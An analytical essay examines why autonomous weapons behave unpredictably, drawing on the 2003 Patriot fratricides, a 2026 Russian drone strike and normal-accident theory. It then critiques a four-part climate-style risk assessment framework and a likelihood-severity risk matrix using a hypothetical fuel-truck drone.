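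Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. UNIDIR describes it as a cause of accidents in fields from aviation to medicine, and notes that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer gives an answer, especially when time is short. Designers can't calculate the effect of this bias from the machine alone, because how carefully operators check depends on how reliable the machine seems to them.

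Staying alert is hard in any case. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of the US Army's air-defence school, asking how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

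Giving control back to people does not always help. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed indicators of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots noticed the loss within 11 seconds, and the aircraft was flying normally, but they then misread what it was doing and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames automated processes whose workings the pilots could not see.

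If a weapon has no supervisor after launch, misplaced trust does its damage beforehand, when a commander decides where to send it.

### A long search without a data link

Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so the crew launching it must already know or suspect where the radar is. Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Suppose both had the same flaw in their targeting software, and a 0.1 per cent chance per minute of encountering something that triggered it. The chance of a wrong strike would be about 0.45 per cent for HARM and 14 per cent for Harpy. In practice the gap would probably be larger, because Harpy also covers more ground each minute.

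The designer doesn't know where a commander will use the weapon. Without a data link, nobody can send it new information if something changes there, or see that it has begun to fail.

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system could do before anyone can correct it. This depends on the search time and area, the warhead, the speed of the attacks and the amount of ammunition. A Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A hypothetical drone with the same sensor, several missiles and 8 to 24 hours of endurance could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

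Designers must also decide what a weapon does if it loses its link to its operators. It could be limited to targets that people have already approved, be allowed to defend itself as well, or be allowed to attack any new target that fits its target profile. The last option, which Scharre calls "fail-deadly", makes a supervised weapon fully autonomous when the link fails, at a time nobody chose. UNIDIR notes that radio silence can preserve surprise, so a commander may prefer to operate without the link.

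### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from an engineer at the manufacturer that the rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and it is more likely to misidentify objects. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

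In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

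The first shoot-down took place over Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The aircraft had just begun its descent towards its base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the descent fitted the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

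The Patriot crew then sent the aircraft a coded radio signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado didn't reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The coalition also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

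At least three of the mechanisms above contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. One was distribution shift. The Defense Science Board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were 9 missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. The operators also trusted the system too much. The missing communications equipment had much the same effect as a missing data link, because people elsewhere knew things about the airspace that the operators did not.

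*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a US military news story, reports US Central Command's finding that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but counted those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported at the time, and killed its pilot. By then, commanders had ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire at once. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an attack. But the batteries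 were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

Why the missile hit the F/A-18 remains unclear. Scharre suggests that the missile's seeker may have locked on to the jet because it happened to be nearby. The Defense Science Board's simpler account is that the system classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do.

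If Hawley is right about the sequence, the accident began with an interaction between machines, and a change that commanders had made for safety made it worse. "Ready" had been the launchers' normal state, but once they were on standby with the system in automatic mode, the word amounted to an order to fire. This procedural change resembled a software update that fixes one error and introduces another.

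### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, whose findings the New York Times reported in August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise its article.

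The investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and which Nvidia makes for civilian uses such as robotics. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. On one unencrypted computer, the experts found images of terrain and code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three people. That drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

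The investigators infer from this evidence that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and find a propane tank there by itself. The lack of an antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The drone could have used the terrain images only to navigate, not to select a target. Only the code is direct evidence of whether the drone chose its own target, and outsiders have to rely on the Ukrainian experts' account of what it contained.

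According to The Insider, the drone never reached a tank because it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. If so, it exploded at that spot because of a navigation failure rather than an error in recognising propane tanks. Unfamiliar surroundings may have contributed to the failure, but its cause is uncertain.

If the investigators are right about how the drone worked, the other mechanisms are easier to identify. Its objective was to find a tank, and it could recognise one without taking into account the people standing beside it. The drone had no data link, so nobody could call it off when people came into view.

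Unpredictability only partly explains these deaths. Anyone who sends explosives to a working petrol station can foresee that customers may be killed. If the drone had found and blown up a propane tank, it might have killed more people.

### Are such accidents normal?

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that designers cannot fully foresee. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads so quickly that people have little time to intervene.

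Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and failed to close again, and its warning light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each failure was preventable, but hardly anyone would have thought of that combination.

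A similar combination of failures caused the loss of the Tornado. Scharre counts three separate failures, in the automatic classification, the friend-or-foe signal and the human check, and thinks the system could have coped with any two of them. UNIDIR points out that additional safeguards also add parts that can fail or interact, and may encourage operators to take more risks, so adding them isn't a complete answer.

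If an accident has probability *p* in each of *n* independent encounters, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, this is 63 per cent after a million encounters and 95 per cent after three million. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units in Iraq could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate that would seem negligible on a test range could therefore lead to a shoot-down.

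Such rates depend heavily on what is counted. The two shoot-downs made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. They were also about one for every 20,000 coalition flights, and a far smaller fraction of the millions of observations. Those observations weren't independent, since the same radar may track the same aircraft many times. The rate per flight is probably the most useful to a pilot, but an operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an object on the screen is really an enemy.

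Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, objects that this theory looks only at systems in use and neglects decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown the longer the computer ran. For example, a clock that loses one second in a million would be 0.36 seconds slow after 100 hours, and a missile travelling at 1,700 metres a second covers about 600 metres in 0.36 seconds. Specialists knew about the Patriot's error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal", because people understood its cause and had a remedy, although the developers didn't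 know how soldiers used the system.

Ding's account fits the Tornado shoot-down better than Perrow's. The friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and was not surprised by the shoot-downs. The F/A-18 shoot-down looks more like Perrow's normal accident, since it required a false track, a new procedure and an ambiguous order, and investigators still could not fully explain it. This difference matters for risk assessment because an assessor can ask soldiers how they use a system and find out which known faults remain, but cannot list combinations of circumstances that nobody has imagined.

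### The record of automated defences

Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, which is one possible argument against the claim that accidents are inevitable. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire at missiles or rockets without waiting for approval. These weapons protect ships, bases and vehicles with people on board or nearby, so their operators can physically switch them off if necessary. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, automatically sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms every target.

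"High reliability" theory, the main rival to Perrow's, holds that organisations can run hazardous technology very safely. Its proponents cite cases such as the US Navy's submarine programme. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction, and in the following 40 years it lost only one, which the programme had not certified. Scharre accepts that the programme worked, but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon.

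Automated air defence has had serious failures. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how such systems affect their operators, examines the destruction of the airliners Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, which Ding blames partly on how contractors had developed the ship's software. A few disasters over several decades could still be consistent with a low accident rate. Calculating that rate would require the total hours these systems had been switched on and the number of harmless objects they had tracked, and Scharre gives neither figure.

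Even a very good record would apply mainly to the conditions in which armed forces have used these weapons. A gun that guards a ship targets fast objects coming towards it, with its crew standing by. A drone searching a town for trucks has neither such distinctive targets nor a crew standing by, so a commander can infer little about the drone's behaviour from the gun's record.

Scharre wants armed forces to assess the risks of autonomous weapons, but warns them not to put much confidence in the results. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

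## What a structured risk assessment examines

NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the danger of a shuttle flight that differed by a factor of 1,000, and nobody can tell from the two figures alone which assumptions caused the difference. A structured risk assessment instead breaks a risk into parts that people can estimate and debate one at a time. Blanchard and colleagues take these parts from climate science.

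### Parts borrowed from climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes climate risk as the result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability acting together. A heatwave is a hazard, a railway in the hot region is exposed to it, and rails that buckle easily make the railway vulnerable. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), which gives guidance to IPCC authors, advises against using "flood risk" to mean only the frequency and intensity of floods, because risk also depends on what the water does to people and ecosystems. By the same reasoning, the risk from a drone depends on the harm its errors do as well as on its error rate.

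Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, add response as a fourth part of risk. During the European heatwave of 2018, for example, ships could not easily replace trains because drought had lowered the rivers and authorities had restricted shipping. The IPCC now describes responses as changing the other three parts. Simpson and colleagues count them separately, partly to draw attention to what decision-makers can do, which may reduce or increase the risk.

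Blanchard and colleagues adopt all four parts and call the components of each part its "drivers". They think the comparison with climate risk is apt because both arise from many interacting factors, depend heavily on context and need an international response.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy military fuel trucks behind the front. The drone has one warhead and no data link. It searches a square five kilometres on each side for 20 minutes and dives at the first vehicle its software identifies as a military fuel truck. Civilian tankers carrying milk, drinking water and heating oil use the same roads.

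### Hazard

The hazard is the source of possible harm, here the armed drone. Blanchard and colleagues list its level of autonomy as one driver, and they distinguish autonomy in choosing targets from autonomy in navigation. They also list the ability to learn during use, the quality of target recognition, the warhead, and the range and duration of the flight. Other drivers are weaknesses common to machine learning. Developers may fit a network so closely to one set of images that it does badly on others, or adapt a network from a task too different from its new one. An enemy may tamper with the training data or design objects that fool the finished network.

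The fuel truck drone doesn't learn in flight, so the assessor can rule out learning as a source of unpredictability. Most of the unpredictability in this part of the assessment comes from target recognition, since nobody knows how the software will classify a type of milk tanker that was missing from its training images. The search adds more because the drone may not cover the whole 25 square kilometres. At 90 kilometres an hour it flies 30 kilometres in 20 minutes. If its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, it can see at most 15 square kilometres, and the commander may not know which 15.

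### Exposure

Exposure covers everything the hazard could reach. Blanchard and colleagues include civilians near the operation, combatants, troops not involved with the weapon, and support staff such as mechanics. They also include bridges, power plants, groundwater and data systems. For the drone, the assessor would list the tankers and their drivers, people at petrol stations, and wells that leaking fuel could contaminate.

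The list also includes legal and moral values, such as the principle of distinction. This can lead to double counting, because a strike that kills a civilian harms a person and may also breach the principle. Combatants are on the list too, and they include the drone's intended victims, the crew of a military fuel truck. If the assessor counts their deaths as harm, a drone that finds its targets more often will look riskier. Reisinger and colleagues tell climate authors to make clear for whom a consequence is adverse, and weapons assessors have even more reason to do so.

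This part involves unpredictability because traffic changes and the drone's route determines which vehicles it meets. Suppose the military trucks have already left when the drone arrives. It has a 60 per cent chance of seeing each civilian tanker and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a military one, so each tanker has a 3 per cent chance of being mistaken for a target. If these chances are independent from one tanker to the next, the probability of a wrong strike is 1 − 0.97ⁿ for *n* tankers, which is about 6 per cent for two tankers and 46 per cent for 20.

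Blanchard and colleagues suggest that all four parts generally affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. In this example, however, a change in exposure alone makes a wrong strike nearly eight times as likely.

### Vulnerability

Vulnerability is how easily the hazard can harm whatever it reaches. Blanchard and colleagues say soldiers are more vulnerable when they are poorly protected, have too little training, are unfamiliar with the weapon or rely on it too much. Civilians may know nothing about the weapon, have no defence against it, or be too poor to move away. Rescuers may have trouble reaching some groups, and people who depend on medical devices can suffer if a strike disrupts those devices. Infrastructure may be fragile or hard to do without. Weak courts and badly defined rules make legal and ethical values more vulnerable.

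The paper also cites research on drone warfare in Afghanistan and Pakistan. It found that civilians who lived with drones overhead suffered psychological harm, that some children stopped going to school, and that women under this stress had higher rates of miscarriage.

In the drone's search area, a strike on a water tanker might leave a village without drinking water, and a burned driver might be two hours from a hospital. Tests of the classifier would not reveal either fact. Unpredictability can also directly make people more vulnerable. If drivers don't know which vehicle outlines the drone attacks, they can't protect themselves by leaving those vehicles at home.

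The boundary between vulnerability and exposure is not always clear. Blanchard and colleagues list proximity to the fighting under vulnerability, although by their own definition it belongs under exposure. An assessor who scored vulnerability and exposure separately and then combined the scores could count proximity twice.

### Response

Response covers the measures that reduce the risk. Blanchard and colleagues list technical measures such as fail-safe mechanisms, warnings, geofencing (software that keeps a weapon inside set boundaries), remote deactivation and limits on operating time. A commander can also change the timing of an attack so that fewer civilians are nearby. Legal measures include outside audits, certification, liability rules, compulsory reporting and standards for data quality. Blanchard and colleagues concede that few measures work well at present, because autonomous weapons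 lack comprehensive regulation.

Without a data link, nobody can deactivate the fuel truck drone remotely, so it depends on its geofence and its 20-minute limit. The geofence may itself be unpredictable. If it relies on satellite navigation and the enemy sends false signals, the drone may leave the square while its calculated position is still inside.

A response can also create a new danger. Simpson and colleagues give the example of Caribbean fishers who move to shallow waters as catches further out decline. Fishing there can damage coral reefs, which reduce wave energy by 97 per cent on average, and this damage leaves the coast more exposed to hurricanes. The 2003 order that put Patriot launchers on standby was a military example. If the fuel truck drone disarms itself after 20 minutes and drops into a field, it does not explode on the people below, but it leaves explosives that a farmer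 or child could find.

Blanchard and colleagues define response only as measures that mitigate risk, which makes it easy to overlook that a safeguard may also cause harm. An assessor can avoid this by entering each safeguard twice, under response for the harm it prevents and under hazard for any harm it may cause.

### How drivers combine

Simpson and colleagues distinguish three levels of complexity in risk assessment. The simplest assessment considers one driver for each part of a risk, a fuller one considers several drivers and how they interact, and the most complex also considers how whole risks affect each other. They warn that assessments which ignore interactions may seriously misjudge a risk. For example, in the 2018 heatwave, strong winds, drought and extreme heat together led to wildfires that killed more than 100 people in the Attica region of Greece.

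Drivers *aggregate* when they are independent but add to the same risk. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021) gives the example of an earthquake and a drought that strike one area at the same time. If the drone has a 3 per cent chance of a classification error and an independent 2 per cent chance of a navigation error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or just under 5 per cent.

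Risk factors *compound* when they affect each other or their effects multiply. At dusk, poor light might double the drone's error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, while tankers returning from their rounds double the number on the road from four to eight. If the drone saw all of them, the expected number of misidentified tankers would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. An assessor who looked at light and traffic separately would find that each doubles the expected number of errors, but might miss that both happen at dusk.

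In a *cascade*, one driver sets off others. Carbon Brief describes drought that kills trees, which makes wildfires more likely, and the wildfires then make landslides more likely. The drone might lose satellite navigation, stray over a town and hit a tanker, starting a fire that closes the only road to the hospital. A cascade can extend well beyond the battlefield. *AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for UNIDIR, points out that malfunctions in AI systems can lead states to misjudge each other and escalate a conflict.

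These distinctions affect how an assessor should combine the chances of different failures. Adding them introduces little error if the chances are small and the failures are independent, but it would be badly wrong in a cascade where the first failure makes the later ones nearly certain.

### Risks outside the weapon

Blanchard and colleagues use "extrinsic risks" for legal, political and economic conditions that can make the weapon more dangerous. Countries on a joint peacekeeping mission may follow different rules for autonomous weapons. A government under political pressure may deploy one before anyone has tested it across all the likely conditions of conflict. Sanctions or a broken supply chain may delay a part needed for safety. If the fuel truck drone's designers had to replace its camera with a cheaper one, test results from the old camera might no longer apply.

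"Ancillary risks" come from the regulation itself. Strict rules may hold back useful technology, including weapons that might comply with the law better than existing ones. Suppose a government bans the fuel truck drone and its army shells the trucks instead. If the shells scatter over several hundred metres, the ban could increase civilian deaths. An assessor therefore has to compare the drone with what the army would otherwise use, applying the same four-part assessment to both. If the realistic alternative is to leave the trucks alone, the ban looks much better.

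### Degrees of predictability and an enemy who adapts

The case for structured risk assessment starts from the claim that an autonomous weapon's predictability is a matter of degree, so it has to be assessed for each weapon and each use.

One objection to the comparison with climate is that an enemy who learns what an assessor expects can do something else, whereas a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are in general unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists look for information and compare ways of attacking before they choose one. Brown and Cox add that an estimate of an adversary's intentions can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it.

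Suppose an assessor predicts that the enemy will keep its fuel trucks in the woods, away from the school, and the commander approves the drone for that reason. If the enemy finds this out, it may park the trucks beside the school, where an attack would be unlawful or at least embarrassing. The forecast would then be wrong because the enemy had learned of it. A secret coin toss between the two locations would have had an even chance of being right.

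According to Rios and Rios Insua, however, Ezell and others defend assessing terrorism risk with event trees, branching diagrams in which analysts give each step towards an attack a probability. People also respond to climate risks, so the contrast with climate is less sharp than it looks. In Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018, wealthier residents invested in private water supplies, and the city lost income from selling water. But those residents wanted water and were not trying to prove the city's forecasters wrong, so the objection still has force.

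Blanchard and colleagues list adversarial attacks and data poisoning as hazard drivers. An assessor who follows them will consider deception, but its probability will still not be stable. The assessor can do without that probability by estimating how much harm would follow from each thing the enemy might do. If fuel trucks beside the school would make the attack unacceptable, the commander needs a way to check for them just before launch, however unlikely the assessor thinks they are. The objection therefore counts against using a single figure for the risk from an adapting enemy, but much less against dividing the risk into parts.

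### The same error with a larger warhead

A given degree of unpredictability matters more if the weapon is more destructive or more civilians are nearby. Suppose the drone strikes the wrong vehicle in a place with one person for every 100 square metres. A warhead that kills everyone within five metres covers about 79 square metres and would kill 0.8 people on average. One that kills everyone within 20 metres covers about 1,257 square metres and would kill 12.6. With a 10 per cent chance of a wrong strike, the expected deaths are 0.08 for the smaller warhead and 1.26 for the larger one.

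If both versions of the drone have the same chance of a wrong strike, the one with the larger warhead is 16 times as deadly, whether that chance is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or unknown. An assessor can therefore rank the two versions without knowing how unpredictable either is. Reisinger and colleagues similarly note that climate scientists may be highly confident that further warming will increase a risk but less confident about how much warming to expect.

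This calculation treats the chance of an error and the number of people nearby as independent, but they may be linked. Military fuel trucks may be hidden in woods, where few civilians go, while civilian tankers spend time at petrol stations. Wrong strikes would then tend to happen where there are more people. If 5,000 people live in the 25 square kilometres, a randomly placed circle with a radius of 20 metres contains 0.25 people on average. An assessor who used that average for a strike at the crowded petrol station would underestimate the deaths by a factor of about 50.

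The remedy is to estimate exposure in the places where the drone is likely to make mistakes. The assessor therefore needs to know something about how the drone's software behaves, as well as how many people are present.

### Assumptions and hazards nobody listed

Dividing a risk into parts can show which assumption matters most. If the assessor expects eight civilian tankers and engineers put the error rate between 4 and 6 per cent, the chance of a wrong strike is between 18 and 25 per cent. If the error rate is known to be 5 per cent but there may be between two and 20 tankers, the chance is between 6 and 46 per cent. In that case the commander would learn more by counting tankers than by testing the classifier further. A single estimate of 22 per cent, based on eight tankers and a 5 per cent error rate, would not show which assumption matters more.

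But an assessor can vary only the assumptions that somebody has written down. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* raises several objections to testing, including that people cannot fully anticipate or measure emergent behaviour. A table with four headings may even make matters worse, because a reader may assume that a filled-in table leaves nothing out.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, accept that people can't directly reduce a hazard they haven't specified, but think that separating the parts of a risk still helps, because people can limit where they use a system and how many others it affects. Engineers who see signs of structural failure in a bridge can close it before they know exactly what is wrong. Likewise, if a commander sends the fuel truck drone only to places with no civilians, an unforeseen error is much less likely to kill one.

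Assessors can also start their list from what they want to protect. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety (2026)* describes this approach for robots. Engineers first list the people and things to protect, then the ways each could be harmed, whatever the cause, and finally the chains of events that might lead to it. For example, they might list a person's arm, then its contact with a moving part of the robot, and then a blocked sensor that could lead to the contact.

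For the drone, an assessor would list "a milk tanker is hit" before thinking of a cause. Keeping milk tankers out of the area then protects them whether or not the cause was listed. The method fails if the list of things to protect is incomplete. An assessor who forgot the village's water supply would probably not think of the water tanker either.

### Comparing one weapon with another

Assessors who use the same parts should be able to compare weapons, but at present they often use different ones. Puscas describes a 2020 RAND scheme that divides the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks, and a 2023 British scheme that sorts AI risks by the stage of a system's life at which they may occur. Puscas's own scheme separates risks of the technology from risks to global security. Three assessors who applied these schemes to the fuel truck drone could each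 produce a sound report, but nobody could compare the reports line by line.

Assessors who use the same headings may still reach different judgements. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), a review of frameworks for assessing AI risks, found that they rely mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions or checklists. Blanchard and colleagues worry that subjective scores could lead regulators to rate similar weapons differently, or one regulator to change its ratings over time. Developers might then regard the results as arbitrary.

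Suppose one team counts two tankers on a Sunday and another counts 20 on a Monday. With the same 5 per cent error rate, the first would report a 6 per cent chance of a wrong strike and the second a 46 per cent chance. If both teams used the same four parts, they could see that they agreed about the drone and disagreed about the traffic, and a third count might settle it.

Comparing the parts of a risk is also more informative than comparing totals. Zanotti and colleagues contrast online recommender systems, which do little harm to each person but reach a great many, with social robots for older adults and children, which reach few people but particularly vulnerable ones. Two weapons with the same overall risk may likewise need different remedies, such as better target recognition for one and a rule against using the other near towns.

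### Lending legitimacy to a weapon

Even an accurate assessment could do harm by making a weapon seem acceptable. A minister who hears that the fuel truck drone has "passed its risk assessment" may not ask whether the army should use such weapons at all. Blanchard and colleagues write that certification by a recognised body typically indicates a lower risk. But a certificate based on tests in open country would be little evidence of how the drone would behave on the roads around a town, and the manufacturer could still advertise it.

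The paper cites Bode and Huelss (2018) for the concern that developing and using autonomous weapons is already changing what people regard as technically and ethically feasible, faster than society can debate what it should accept. It also cites the sociologist Ulrich Beck for the idea that too much attention to managing risk can undermine a community's aims and values.

Some critics of autonomous weapons nevertheless want risk-based rules. *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons*, by the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, favours them and would require states to keep human control over selecting and engaging targets. The fuel truck drone would apparently fail that requirement even if it never hit a civilian vehicle. Blanchard and colleagues also allow an assessment to end in a ban.

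Whether a risk assessment gives a weapon undeserved legitimacy depends largely on who does the assessment and whether a bad result can stop the weapon. The objection that it does is serious if the manufacturer does the assessment after the army has placed its order. The objection is weaker if the assessor is an independent body that can refuse approval and publishes its assumptions, because critics can then use the assessment to argue against the weapon.

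### Measuring unpredictability or measuring harm

Blanchard and colleagues claim that risk assessment helps to quantify a weapon's unpredictability and shows how much risk the weapon poses, but an assessor could do either without the other.

Measured by the Brier score, the drone could be about 25 times more unpredictable at a disused airfield than at a busy petrol station, yet far less dangerous. Suppose the airfield has some empty civilian tankers and no people, and the best forecast is a 50 per cent chance that the drone will hit a tanker. The average penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible for the best forecast of a yes-or-no event, but a strike would kill nobody. At the petrol station, the software misidentifies almost every tanker as a military one, and the chance of a wrong strike is 99 per cent. The average penalty is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, but a dozen people may die.

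The four parts are much better suited to measuring harm. Exposure and vulnerability explain why the petrol station is worse, and comparing the two warheads required no figure for unpredictability. But somebody has to obtain the 99 and 50 per cent figures from tests, combat records or expert judgement before the assessor can use them, because the framework does not supply them.

The framework contributes something to the first claim. By varying the number of tankers, the assessor found that the chance of a wrong strike could be from 6 to 46 per cent, which indicates how little the commander knows and what information would help. But the assessor calculated that range by assuming a 5 per cent error rate and independent errors. If the software consistently mistakes the local dairy's tankers for military ones, and half of the 20 tankers belong to that dairy, the chance of a wrong strike is well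 over 99 per cent.

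## Scoring likelihood, severity and strength of knowledge

An assessor scoring the risk from the fuel truck drone must first estimate the chance of a wrong strike from an error rate and the number of civilian trucks.

### From an error rate to the chance of a wrong strike

Suppose the software misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian trucks, and the drone sees all 60 civilian trucks in the search area. If the errors are independent, the probability that the software identifies all 60 correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so the chance of at least one error is about 45 per cent.

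This figure depends heavily on the error rate. At 0.5 per cent the chance is 26 per cent, and at 2 per cent it is 70 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the drone meets no military truck before it makes a mistake. If one of the 61 trucks is military, the software recognises it nine times out of ten, and the drone meets the trucks in random order, then the chance of a wrong strike is about 27 per cent, because the drone often uses its only warhead on the military truck first.

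An assessor must also find out what the 1 per cent refers to. If it is the error rate per picture, and the camera takes three pictures of each truck, the software has 180 chances to make a mistake. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent. But three pictures of the same truck taken a second apart are nearly identical, so the true figure lies between 45 and 84 per cent.

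Errors about different trucks may not be independent either, because they can have a common cause. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI weapons, and an unfamiliar environment can affect how the software identifies every truck there. Suppose the software makes no errors on clear days and misidentifies 2 per cent of civilian trucks on hazy ones, and half of all days are hazy. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a wrong strike is zero on a clear day and 70 per cent on a hazy one, which averages 35 per cent. The 45 per cent figure is therefore too low for hazy days and too high for clear days and for the average.

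In this example, clustering makes a single drone safer on average but makes the worst days worse. Blanchard and colleagues mention that errors can also cluster when one malfunction triggers a chain reaction that leads to several unintended attacks.

### The proposed risk matrix

Blanchard and colleagues propose a risk matrix, a table that assigns a rating to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. They adapt it from an earlier matrix by Ni, Chen and Chen, and its four ratings are negligible, low, high and extreme.

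| Severity of harm | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The paper gives the likelihoods as fractions from 0 to 1 but labels them with a percentage sign. It does not define the five severities.

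If an assessor regards a wrong strike as serious harm, the fuel truck drone's 45 per cent gives a rating of high. The rating becomes extreme if the error rate is 2 per cent instead of 1.

A small change in likelihood near the edge of a band can greatly change the risk rating. With a 1 per cent error rate and 22 civilian trucks, the chance of a wrong strike is 19.8 per cent, and the risk of serious harm is rated negligible. With one more truck, the chance rises to 20.6 per cent and the rating rises to high, skipping low.

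The rating also depends on whether likelihood is measured per truck, per flight or over several flights, which Blanchard and colleagues do not specify. For major harm, the drone's 1 per cent chance of an error per truck gives a rating of low, while its 45 per cent chance per flight gives a rating of high. Over ten such flights, a wrong strike is almost certain, and the rating is extreme.

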